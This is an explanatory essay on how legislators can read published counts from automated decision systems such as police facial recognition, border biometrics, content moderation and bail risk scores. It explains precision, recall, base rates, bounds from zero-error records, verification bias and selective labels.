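# What outcome counts tell legislators about automated decision systems

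## What legislators are told about automated decisions

Police forces, border agencies and online platforms use software to screen large numbers of people and posts for the few that call for action. They commonly account for this software with outcome counts, which are published totals of what a system did or led to, such as alerts, arrests, refusals of entry, removals and reversals on appeal. Legislators see these totals in briefings, testimony, annual reports and press releases.

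Three recent examples show what these counts look like. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in London raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, that 2,067 of them were true, and that these led to 962 arrests. Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) reports border totals announced by Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for home affairs. Over a year, the Entry/Exit System, the EU's digital register of short-stay visitors from outside the Union, recorded 210 million entries, and 70,000 people were turned away. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30 percent of the 165 million that users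 appealed.

To interpret any of these figures, legislators need to know at what stage of the system's process the count was taken and what a correct decision would have been.

### From a case to a count

A case is one thing that the system judges, such as a face in a crowd, a traveller at a passport desk or an online post. Suppose a man walks past a police camera and it captures his face. The first count the police can take is the number of faces scanned, which POST puts at 4.6 million across England and Wales in 2024. If he walks back an hour later, he adds a second scan to that count.

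Software then turns the features of his face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of everyone on a watchlist of people the police or the courts want to find. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The police set a threshold before the deployment, and the system raises an alert (or flag) for any score above it. POST mentions 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the setting in some police systems. If the man's scores all stay below the threshold, the system deletes his image and nobody reviews it. Raising the threshold cuts false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the watchlist, so the yearly number of alerts depends partly on the threshold the police chose.

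If a score passes the threshold, officers near the camera receive an alert, which the police can count. The officers compare the two faces, perhaps stop the man and ask his name, and decide what to do. The police can then count correct alerts and, later, arrests, though a correct alert need not lead to an arrest. Any charge or conviction may come months later and be recorded by another institution. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the Metropolitan Police's figures from the start and end of this process for a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, one of which led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

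Face matching at a border follows the same steps, except that a failure to match is the alert. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025) describes a system in which the agency assembles a gallery of existing photographs of the people due on a flight, from passports, visas and earlier crossings, and compares each traveller's live photograph with it. An arriving traveller who matches goes on to an officer's inspection. If a traveller doesn't match, an officer checks the document by hand or takes fingerprints, and in rare cases sends the traveller for further inspection. The system should flag impostors, so an honest traveller who fails to match because of an old photograph is a false positive, and an impostor whom the software accepts as the passport's owner is a miss.

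A border agency can publish the number of travellers it checked, the number it sent for further inspection, or the number of impostors it caught. *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the American total of travellers checked has reached a billion. Even a simple total like this should state its unit. Oslobođenje reported 210 million entries for the European system, while The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) had reported 160 million "entries and exits" some weeks earlier. A tourist who enters and leaves once adds one to a count of entries but two to a count of entries and exits.

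Software on a platform often acts on a post before a person checks it. It scores the post against the platform's rules and may remove it at once, and a person may look at it only when the user appeals. Platforms can count removals, appeals and reversals. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* cites 66.6 million actions by Meta against nudity and sexual activity in one quarter of late 2024. The 50 million reversals reported by the European Commission were made after appeals, and they are not limited to decisions that software made.

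### Right and wrong decisions

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, and somebody has to establish it independently of the system. Once it is known, each case falls into one of four cells. In an invented example, 1,000,000 people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The system raises 90 alerts, 80 of them correct.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
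| Alert | 80 (rightly flagged) | 10 (false positives) | 90 |
| No alert | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 999,890 (rightly left alone) | 999,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Precision, the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged: 80 / 90, or 88.9 percent.
- Recall, the share of cases that should have been flagged that were flagged: 80 / 100, or 80 percent.
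- The false positive rate, the share of cases that should not be flagged that are flagged all the same: 10 / 999,900, or about 0.001 percent.
- The base rate, or prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly of the kind the system looks for: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 percent.

The ten false positives can be measured against the number of alerts or the number of people who are not on the watchlist. One alert in nine is wrong, while the system wrongly flags about one in 100,000 people who are not on the list. Both figures are correct, but a reader given only one would get a very different picture from a reader given only the other. POST names the second, the false positive rate, as the main measure of accuracy for facial recognition. When hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, that rate can be tiny even if a large share of the alerts are wrong.

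Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is even less helpful. The system in the example decided 999,970 of 1,000,000 cases correctly, or 99.997 percent, but a camera that never raised an alert would have scored 99.99 percent.

Changing the threshold moves cases between the cells. Suppose the police raise it and the same crowd now sets off 62 alerts, 60 of them correct. Precision rises to 97 percent and recall falls to 60 percent. The force could truthfully report that false alerts had fallen from ten to two, but it would also have missed 40 people on the list, up from 20.

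Some of the cells are much harder to fill than others. The system's log records the 90 alerts, but a person has to check each one to sort them into 80 and 10, and finding the 20 misses requires knowing which people on the list walked past. Davy, a former data scientist in content moderation, distinguishes operational metrics, which record what a platform did (posts blocked, appeals received), from evaluation metrics, which add a human judgement about whether the decisions were right under the platform's own rules. Precision, recall and prevalence are evaluation metrics, while arrests, refusals and removals are operational. London's 2,067 true alerts fall between the two, because somebody had to judge each alert but not the people the system didn't flag.

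### Five meanings of "as intended"

A legislature that asks whether a system behaves as intended may be asking whether it flags the right cases, misses few of the cases it should flag, treats groups of people alike, is used by its operators only as the law and their own rules authorise, or achieves its purpose.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system flags. The two kinds of error harm different people. A false alert can lead police to stop a passer-by, while a miss leaves a wanted person at large. Davy makes the same point about platforms, where low precision curtails lawful users' freedom of expression and low recall exposes everyone else to harmful material. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag trades one kind of error against the other, and that choice is as much political as technical.

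To check for equal treatment, legislators need the same table for each group. Suppose all ten false alerts in the example fall on members of a group that makes up a tenth of the crowd. That group's false positive rate is then about 0.01 percent, ten times the overall figure, and everyone else's is zero. The totals are the same however the false alerts are distributed among groups. POST cites 2025 tests in which an algorithm that British police commonly use to search images after a crime produced more false positives for Black and Asian faces. It also cites a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory that found no difference between population groups. A legislature therefore needs the comparison for the software and threshold that its police use.

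A search can find the right person and still be unauthorised. POST reports that police forces searched for faces in the UK passport database, which holds images of over 45 million people, and that some campaigners called this a breach of the right to privacy. Whether they were right depends on the law and on what the passport holders could expect, not on the number of correct matches.

Purpose is the hardest of the five to measure. U.S. Customs and Border Protection gives several aims for photographing foreign travellers, including catching impostors, finding people who overstay their visas and identifying known or suspected terrorists. The agency states that the technology matches travellers at a rate above 98 percent. It names better security as the primary benefit of its rule but reports that it could not quantify that benefit, though it estimated the net cost at roughly $68 million to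 $70 million a year. The high match rate is good evidence that the queue will move, but much weaker evidence that the system will catch terrorists or impostors, because they are a very small share of the people in the queue.

### How totals became a form of oversight

Annual totals were a check on state surveillance long before police had facial recognition. When the US Congress set rules for wiretapping in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, it also required that it receive a yearly report. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts collects these reports on its *Wiretap Reports* page. Under section 2519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reports concerning intercepted wire, oral, or electronic communications*, judges must report each January the wiretap orders that expired in the preceding year and the applications they refused. Prosecutors must report as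 well, and the Administrative Office must send Congress the resulting report by 30 June.

The *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 24 percent fewer than in 2024. Federal judges authorised 873 and state judges 862. Drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 51 percent of applications. The average wiretap ran for 47 days and, where prosecutors supplied cost data, cost $92,963. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. By the end of the year the wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions.

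Trials take time, so the law also requires prosecutors to file supplementary reports on wiretaps from earlier years. In 2025 these reports added 1,217 convictions, more than twice as many as that year's wiretaps had produced. Judging wiretapping by its first-year convictions would therefore badly underrate it. The office also received no data from prosecutors on 329 wiretaps that judges had authorised, in some cases perhaps because a report might have endangered a continuing investigation.

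The form works reasonably well for wiretapping. A judge approves each order, so a count of orders is direct evidence of how often officials use the power and under whose authority. Software does not pick the suspects, so nobody needs to read the 5,633 arrests as a measure of its accuracy.

Other reports follow the same pattern. The Virginia General Assembly's *Annual Report on the Number of Applications for Intercept Orders* (2025) covers applications, refusals, arrests, convictions and costs, and the U.S. Department of Justice counts its applications for business records in foreign-intelligence cases. Online platforms first published totals voluntarily, and the EU's Digital Services Act then made such reports compulsory. Davy finds that the Act's metrics closely resemble a list, in the European Commission's 2020 consultation, of what companies were already publishing.

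Officials and legislators now offer totals of this kind as evidence that a system works. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, titled a statement *Entry/Exit System is delivering for Europe's security*. In January 2026, a senior U.S. Customs and Border Protection official told a House subcommittee that the effectiveness of the agency's cargo and vehicle scanners "is clear" (Sabatino, 2026, *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*). Officers review the scanners' X-ray and gamma-ray images, and the agency plans to use AI for part of that review. Sabatino supported the claim with a year's totals: over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles scanned, 110,000 pounds of narcotics seized, and about $2.2 million in undeclared cash and 66 hidden passengers found. The testimony contains no estimate of what the scanned vehicles carried through undetected.

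## What a published count leaves undetermined

Totals from police cameras leave out misses too. Suppose the force in the invented example publishes only that it scanned 1,000,000 faces and got 90 alerts, 80 of them confirmed. Readers can work out precision from these figures but not recall, which also depends on how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

The earlier calculation assumed that there were 100 of them. The police would publish exactly the same totals if there had been 2,000.

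| | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Confirmed alerts | 80 | 80 |
| People on the watchlist who walked past | 100 | 2,000 |
| Misses | 20 | 1,920 |
| Recall | 80 percent | 4 percent |
| False positive rate | 0.001 percent | 0.001 percent |

In the second crowd, 24 of every 25 wanted people walk by without an alert. The false positive rate is nearly the same for both crowds, because almost everyone in each is not on the list. The totals determine only the product of recall and the base rate, which is 80 confirmed alerts per million faces. A deployment ten times as long would produce larger totals but still wouldn't determine either factor.

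Surrey Police's *Policy Document for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Technology* (2025), which also covers Sussex, calls recall the "True Recognition Rate". It states that a force can measure this rate only by "seeding" the crowd with people it knows, such as its own staff, and counting how often the system recognises them.

In Essex, the estimated number of misses depends heavily on which test of the software is used. Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* reports 173 alerts from 353,000 attempted matches and cites two evaluations. The National Physical Laboratory measured recall of 89 percent, while Cambridge University, with the threshold at 55, found that the system recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist. If all 173 alerts were correct, the first result implies about 21 misses and the second implies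 nearly 173.

### Ranges instead of single values

Economists have a method for data like these called partial identification, which Manski (2026) describes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. It uses data and stated assumptions to confine a quantity to a range instead of a single value. Manski distinguishes identification problems from sampling error. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not an identification problem, which only better data or further assumptions can reduce.

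His basic case is missing outcomes. Suppose someone wants to know what share *q* of a population has some trait, but can observe only a fraction *s* of the population. Among the observed, the share is *q₁*. Among the rest it could be anything from 0 to 1, so:

*q₁s* ≤ *q* ≤ *q₁s* + (1 − *s*)

The width of the range is 1 − *s*, the fraction nobody observed. In the camera example, officers checked 90 of 1,000,000 faces, so the share of passers-by on the watchlist could be anywhere from 0.008 percent to 99.999 percent, and recall anywhere from 0.008 percent to 100 percent.

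Ranges this wide have discouraged people from using the method. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski starts from the widest range and narrows it with assumptions, keeping track of how believable each one is. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

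For the camera, the watchlist might provide a fairly safe assumption. If it holds 500 people and none of them passes twice, at most 500 wanted people walked by, and recall is at least 16 percent. A stronger assumption would use a seeded test. If the test puts recall between 70 and 85 percent, and wanted people are as easy to recognise as police volunteers, then between 94 and 114 wanted people passed, and the camera missed between 14 and 34 of them. That range is far more useful, but wanted people may be harder to recognise than volunteers because they may look at the ground when they see a police van.

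The system picked out those 90 faces because they resembled people on the watchlist, so they don't represent the whole crowd. Assuming that missing cases resemble the observed ones, as researchers often do, would lead to the absurd conclusion that 88.9 percent of the crowd was on the watchlist. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may misrepresent an algorithm's performance.

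A range can still be enough for a decision. If a legislature demands recall of at least 10 percent, the 500-name watchlist is enough to decide whether the system meets it, but a demand for 50 percent would require the seeded test. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for algorithms that inform decisions such as bail. Under particular measures of accuracy and fairness, the available data sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved, whatever the missing outcomes were. They can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups they compare and no less fair.

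### False alerts per scan and per alert

In real reports, the false alert rate also differs widely depending on whether it is calculated per scan or per alert. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that a five-month police trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine incorrect alerts. The police put the error rate at 0.00065 percent of scans, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides the same nine errors by the trial's 292 alerts and gets 3.08 percent.

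The two rates are linked by a third, the number of alerts per scan:

false alerts per scan = false alerts per alert × alerts per scan

In the Western Australian trial, the system raised 292 alerts, about one for every 4,700 faces scanned. Even if every alert had been wrong, the error rate per scan would have been 0.021 percent, and the police could have called the system 99.98 percent accurate. Surrey Police's policy suggests that false alerts should normally stay at or below 0.1 percent of the people scanned. For a crowd as large as the one scanned in Western Australia, that would permit about 1,380 false alerts, nearly five times the total number of alerts in the trial.

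The rate per scan falls whenever scans grow faster than false alerts. If the number of scans doubles while false alerts stay at nine, the rate halves. More scanning usually brings more false alerts, so the rate should stay roughly level if the new faces are like the old ones. But some scans carry almost no chance of an alert, such as when the camera captures a face too poorly to match it with anyone, or scans the same commuter twice a day for months. These scans lower the rate per scan without changing the rate per alert.

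A trial at London railway stations shows how far apart the two rates can be. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That false match was the system's only alert, according to Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026). The error rate was therefore 100 percent per alert but below 0.0002 percent per scan, less than a third of Western Australia's per-scan rate.

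### Why precision depends on the crowd

The railway result doesn't necessarily mean that the software was bad. Let *r* be recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate. Out of *N* people, *Nb* are on the watchlist and the system flags *rNb* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are not on the list, and the system flags *fN*(1 − *b*) of them by mistake. Precision is the first group of alerts divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

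precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The next table keeps the invented camera's recall at 80 percent and its false positive rate at 0.001 percent, and changes only the crowd.

| People on the watchlist per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 98.8 percent |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 88.9 percent |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 44.4 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 percent |

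The same software at the same threshold is nearly always right in one place and always wrong in another. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics expert quoted in Российская газета on the railway trial, says several things have to come together, including the choice of site, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the likelihood that particular people are present. High precision may therefore reflect where the police parked the van as much as the quality of the algorithm. Comparing two forces' precision means little without some idea of how many wanted people passed each camera.

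### Four reasons a count can rise

Adding the true and false alerts gives the number to expect from a deployment:

expected alerts = *N* × (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Every quantity on the right can change from one year to the next. The police may scan more people (*N*). More of those people may be wanted (*b*), because crime has risen or because the police have put more names on the list. The police may lower the threshold, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Or the software may improve, so that recall rises with no increase in false positives. Each of these could lift the invented camera's count from 90 alerts to 108:

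| What changed | Faces scanned | On the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Total alerts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 80% |
| More use | 1,200,000 | 120 | 96 | 12 | 108 | 80% |
| More wanted people | 1,000,000 | 122 | 98 | 10 | 108 | 80% |
| Lower threshold | 1,000,000 | 100 | 88 | 20 | 108 | 88% |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 100 | 98 | 10 | 108 | 98% |

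If a force publishes only its alerts, readers can't tell these cases apart. They could detect the extra use from the number of scans, and the number of false alerts would suggest the lower threshold. But the force would publish the same figures (1,000,000 scans and 108 alerts, 98 of them correct) whether there were more wanted people or the software had improved. Readers therefore couldn't tell a possible rise in crime from an improvement in the technology.

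In Western Australia's facial recognition trial, more scanning explains nearly all of the growth in arrests. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) gave interim totals of more than 900,000 faces, 209 alerts and 79 arrests. By the end of the trial there had been 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Arrests rose by 54 percent, but scans rose by roughly as much, so the police made about nine arrests per 100,000 faces at both points. Alerts per 100,000 faces fell from about 23 to 21. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) points out that the police figures don't specify how the arrests relate to the alerts, so 122 / 292 can't be taken as the share of alerts that led to an arrest.

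The threshold matters especially because the operator controls it. In Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight Digital Barriers*, Rob Watts, president of Corsight AI, which supplies Essex Police's algorithm, says that accuracy is "also a matter of settings". He says a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only when the system is very sure, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at a match with only 90 percent certainty. Both choices may be sensible, but a year's alerts under one setting are not comparable with a year's under the other.

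### When a force reports no errors

In January 2026 Sussex Police described their facial recognition as "100 percent" accurate. They had scanned 180,000 faces, and all 61 alerts had correctly identified someone on a watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That claim is about precision, but the policy Sussex shares with Surrey defines accuracy by recall and the rate of false alerts. Recall cannot be calculated from the 61 correct alerts.

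Even the claim about precision is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each alert has the same chance *p* of being false, and the alerts are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. A single alert is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* alerts in a row are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event:

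(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. For 61 alerts the limit is 4.8 percent, so the Sussex record is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a system that gets nearly one alert in 20 wrong.

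Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for reading reports of operations without complications, provided *n* is above 30. For Sussex it gives 4.9 percent. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

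Smaller error rates would often produce a clean record. If one alert in 100 were false, the probability of 61 correct alerts in a row would be 54 percent. At Western Australia's rate of 3.08 percent, it would be about 15 percent. Sussex would need about 300 alerts without an error to show that its error rate is below 1 percent.

The 4.8 percent limit is a ceiling, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information, which here would include other forces' results. London's ten false alerts out of 2,077 suggest that the true figure for Sussex may well be below 1 percent, if Sussex's software, settings and crowds are similar to London's.

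The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the alerts are independent. The 61 alerts came from eight deployments, and alerts from the same van on the same day share the same light, camera angle and operators. The same person may also set off several alerts, and recognising him a second time is hardly a new test. If errors clustered, so that whole deployments went well or badly, the effective sample size would be closer to eight than to 61. Eight deployments without errors are compatible with errors in up to 31 percent of deployments.

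Readers also need to know how the force looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, lists two questions to ask about any report of zero events. One is how the researchers looked for them, and the other is how many patients they studied and for how long. Surrey Police's policy distinguishes false alerts that the software generates from those that remain after an operator has dismissed obvious mistakes. Zero false alerts after the operator's check would be good news for passers-by, but that count would describe the software and the operator together. Nobody checked the roughly 179,900 faces that raised no alert. *Missing data as data* illustrates the general problem with an example about burglaries. If no one reports a burglary, that is much better evidence that none occurred when 99 percent of residents have answered than when 10 percent have.

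### One total for many places

Forces usually add up results from many sites, and a total can hide a site where the system works badly. Suppose a force runs ten cameras. In the first year, nine cameras each raise 100 alerts, of which two are false. The tenth is in poor light and raises 20 alerts, of which 12 are false. In the second year, the force runs the nine good cameras for much longer and runs the tenth as before.

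| | False alerts, year 1 | False alerts, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good sites together | 18 of 900 (2 percent) | 90 of 3,600 (2.5 percent) |
| Tenth site | 12 of 20 (60 percent) | 13 of 20 (65 percent) |
| All ten sites | 30 of 920 (3.3 percent) | 103 of 3,620 (2.8 percent) |

The force could truthfully announce that its overall share of false alerts had fallen, even though the share had risen both at the tenth site and across the other nine combined. The overall share fell only because a larger proportion of alerts came from the more accurate cameras. People who walk past the tenth camera would learn nothing about its alerts from either year's overall share.

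Separate figures for each site can also mislead, because small numbers vary a lot by chance. Essex Police once reported 99.9997 percent accuracy with a single false match, in a deployment of nearly 40,000 scans. That deployment's error rate per scan was about eight times the overall rate, but a single error would have raised the rate wherever it occurred, so it is poor evidence of a bad site. A site with 20 alerts and no errors could still have an underlying error rate of almost 14 percent. Site counts are most useful alongside the total, so that readers can look for large differences without making too much of small ones.

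Western Australia's trial covered 43 locations, and Bot Mutiny gives separate figures for three operations at the Perth Royal Show. Police scanned 223,749 faces there and received 15 alerts, or about 7 per 100,000 faces, compared with 24 per 100,000 in the rest of the trial. The show may have attracted fewer people on the list, or the cameras may have missed more of them in the crowd, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

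## Why errors appear only where someone looks

To learn whether the cameras at the Perth Royal Show missed anyone, the police would have had to check faces that raised no alert. Organisations mostly check cases where a system has raised an alert, an official has doubts or someone has complained. They rarely check cases at random, so the errors they find depend on which cases they choose to check.

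### Verification bias

Doctors faced this problem long before police forces did. A biopsy can show whether a man has prostate cancer, but doctors recommend one mainly to men whose blood test result is above a set level, so they learn little about cancer among other men. Estimates of the blood test's accuracy that use only biopsied men are therefore skewed, a problem called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

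Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented screening programme for 500 patients:

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, for an apparent recall of 91 percent. But three-quarters of the flagged patients had a biopsy and only a tenth of the others did, so a missed cancer had much less chance of coming to light. The correction scales each row up to its full size. Let *n₁* and *n₂* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and *p₁* and *p₂* the shares of biopsies in each row that found cancer:

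recall = *n₁p₁* / (*n₁p₁* + *n₂p₂*)

Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50, so recall is 67 / 117, or 57 percent. The false positive rate improves from 42 percent to 9 percent, because the earlier figure left out most healthy patients with normal scans, who seldom had a biopsy.

Precision needs no correction here, as long as doctors chose patients for biopsy only by their scans. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is also biased if other information about the patient affects the choice. The correction for recall relies on the same assumption. If doctors biopsied the patients with normal scans who looked ill, a cancer rate of one-eighth would be too high for the other 360, and the true recall would be above 57 percent.

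The correction is also unstable when checks find few misses. Corrected recall would be 77 percent if the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, 87 percent if they had found one, and 100 percent if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100 percent recall after correction. Its checks had found no misses, and a single miss would have lowered the figure to 70 percent.

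Misses are even harder to estimate for a police camera. The invented camera has a true recall of 80 percent and missed 20 people among the 999,910 who raised no alert. If the police checked 1,000 of those at random, they would have a 98 percent chance of finding no misses and estimating recall at 100 percent. If they found one, they would scale it up to 1,000 misses and estimate recall at 7 percent.

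Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals. Misses are easier to count when cases are discovered whether or not the system raises an alert. This often happens in hospitals, where doctors also diagnose sepsis in patients the software hasn't flagged. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside evaluation of one widely used sepsis model. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients.

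### Selective labels and the bail study

A doctor can biopsy a patient whose scan looked normal, but some other decisions remove the evidence that would show whether they were right. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. Labels are selective when people learn the truth only for cases that received a certain decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a consultant on small loans. The lender knew which approved applicants had repaid, but had no repayment data for those its officers refused. It could therefore check an AI system that was stricter than its officers, but not one that was more generous. Refusals at a border create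 the same problem, since officials rarely learn what a traveller they turned away would have done.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 fail to return. To test an algorithm, researchers have it rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, then treat the riskiest 100 as if they had been jailed. Because those 100 were actually released, the court already knows which of them returned. If 60 failed to return, the algorithm would have left 800 people free with 120 failures, 20 fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of releases.

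Every outcome in that comparison is real, but contraction works only if cases reach the judges more or less at random. Otherwise, the strict judge may have had riskier defendants. The method also assumes that the algorithm would jail the 100 people the lenient judge jailed, and it cannot be used to test an algorithm that releases more than 90 percent of defendants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age whether someone would fail to appear in court, which is mostly what the study means by "crime". In a simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9 percent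 fewer people with no increase in crime. The gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

Those figures depend on outcomes that nobody observed, because the algorithm would free some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This method overstates the algorithm's benefits if judges jailed people for sound reasons missing from the file, such as their behavior in court. The researchers tested for this problem using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and concluded that large gains remained. The study is good evidence that judges release some very risky defendants and jail some safer ones. The exact percentages are less certain, because they describe a policy that no court had tried.

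### What a randomised trial adds

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which a scientific journal published in 2025. In a randomly chosen subset of bail hearings, the judge received risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature.

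A judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone who then misbehaves, and the court can count those cases. Call their share of all cases *m*. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved. If *g* is the share of all arrestees who would behave if released, and *w* is the share whom the judge did release and who behaved, the second kind of error has the share *g* − *w*. So:

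error rate = *m* + *g* − *w*

Nobody knows *g*. But because chance decided which judges' hearings came with a score, *g* should be the same in both groups, and it drops out when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

difference in error rates = (*m₁* − *w₁*) − (*m₀* − *w₀*)

Everything left in the formula is on record, so the trial can show whether scores help judges, even though it cannot show how often judges are wrong. This assumes that the score affects arrestees' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if judges told arrestees about their scores.

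Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the formula's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of the 943 cases where they did not see it and in 24 percent of the 948 cases where they did.

The formula never made the decision alone in the trial, so its own performance can only be estimated as a range. In the group without scores, the judge demanded cash bail in 89 cases, or 9.4 percent, where the formula would have released the person. Anywhere from none to all of these people might have misbehaved if released, so either the formula or the judge could have been right every time. As D'Amour explains, the width of the range depends on the share of such cases. When both kinds of error count equally, the width is twice that share, or about 19 percentage points here. Combining the two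 groups of hearings narrows the range. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the narrower range was enough to show that the formula alone made more errors than the judges, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved.

This does not contradict the New York result. The Wisconsin formula is a fixed scoring rule, while the New York algorithm learned from local records. The New York study also simulated replacing judges' decisions, whereas the Wisconsin trial mainly tested giving judges advice. A legislature considering a risk score would learn more from the Wisconsin design because it tests the product the court would use.

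### Which assumptions buy an exact answer

Courts that have not run an experiment can still learn from differences between judges. In the two-judge example, the lenient judge's cases show that between 180 and 280 of 1,000 defendants would fail to return if released, depending on how many of the 100 in jail would have done so. The strict judge's cases give a range of 140 to 340. Both judges drew from the same pool of defendants, so, leaving chance aside, the true figure must lie within both ranges, which puts it between 180 and 280. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive the tightest ranges of this kind and state when an exact answer is possible.

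The exact formula divides the lenient judge's extra failures by the extra releases. In the example, that gives 40 / 100, or 40 percent, which is impossible because the ceiling is 28 percent. The formula goes wrong because it treats the extra 100 people as typical of all defendants, when they are far riskier. In practice, researchers would apply it to defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which helps, but Chen and colleagues themselves consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

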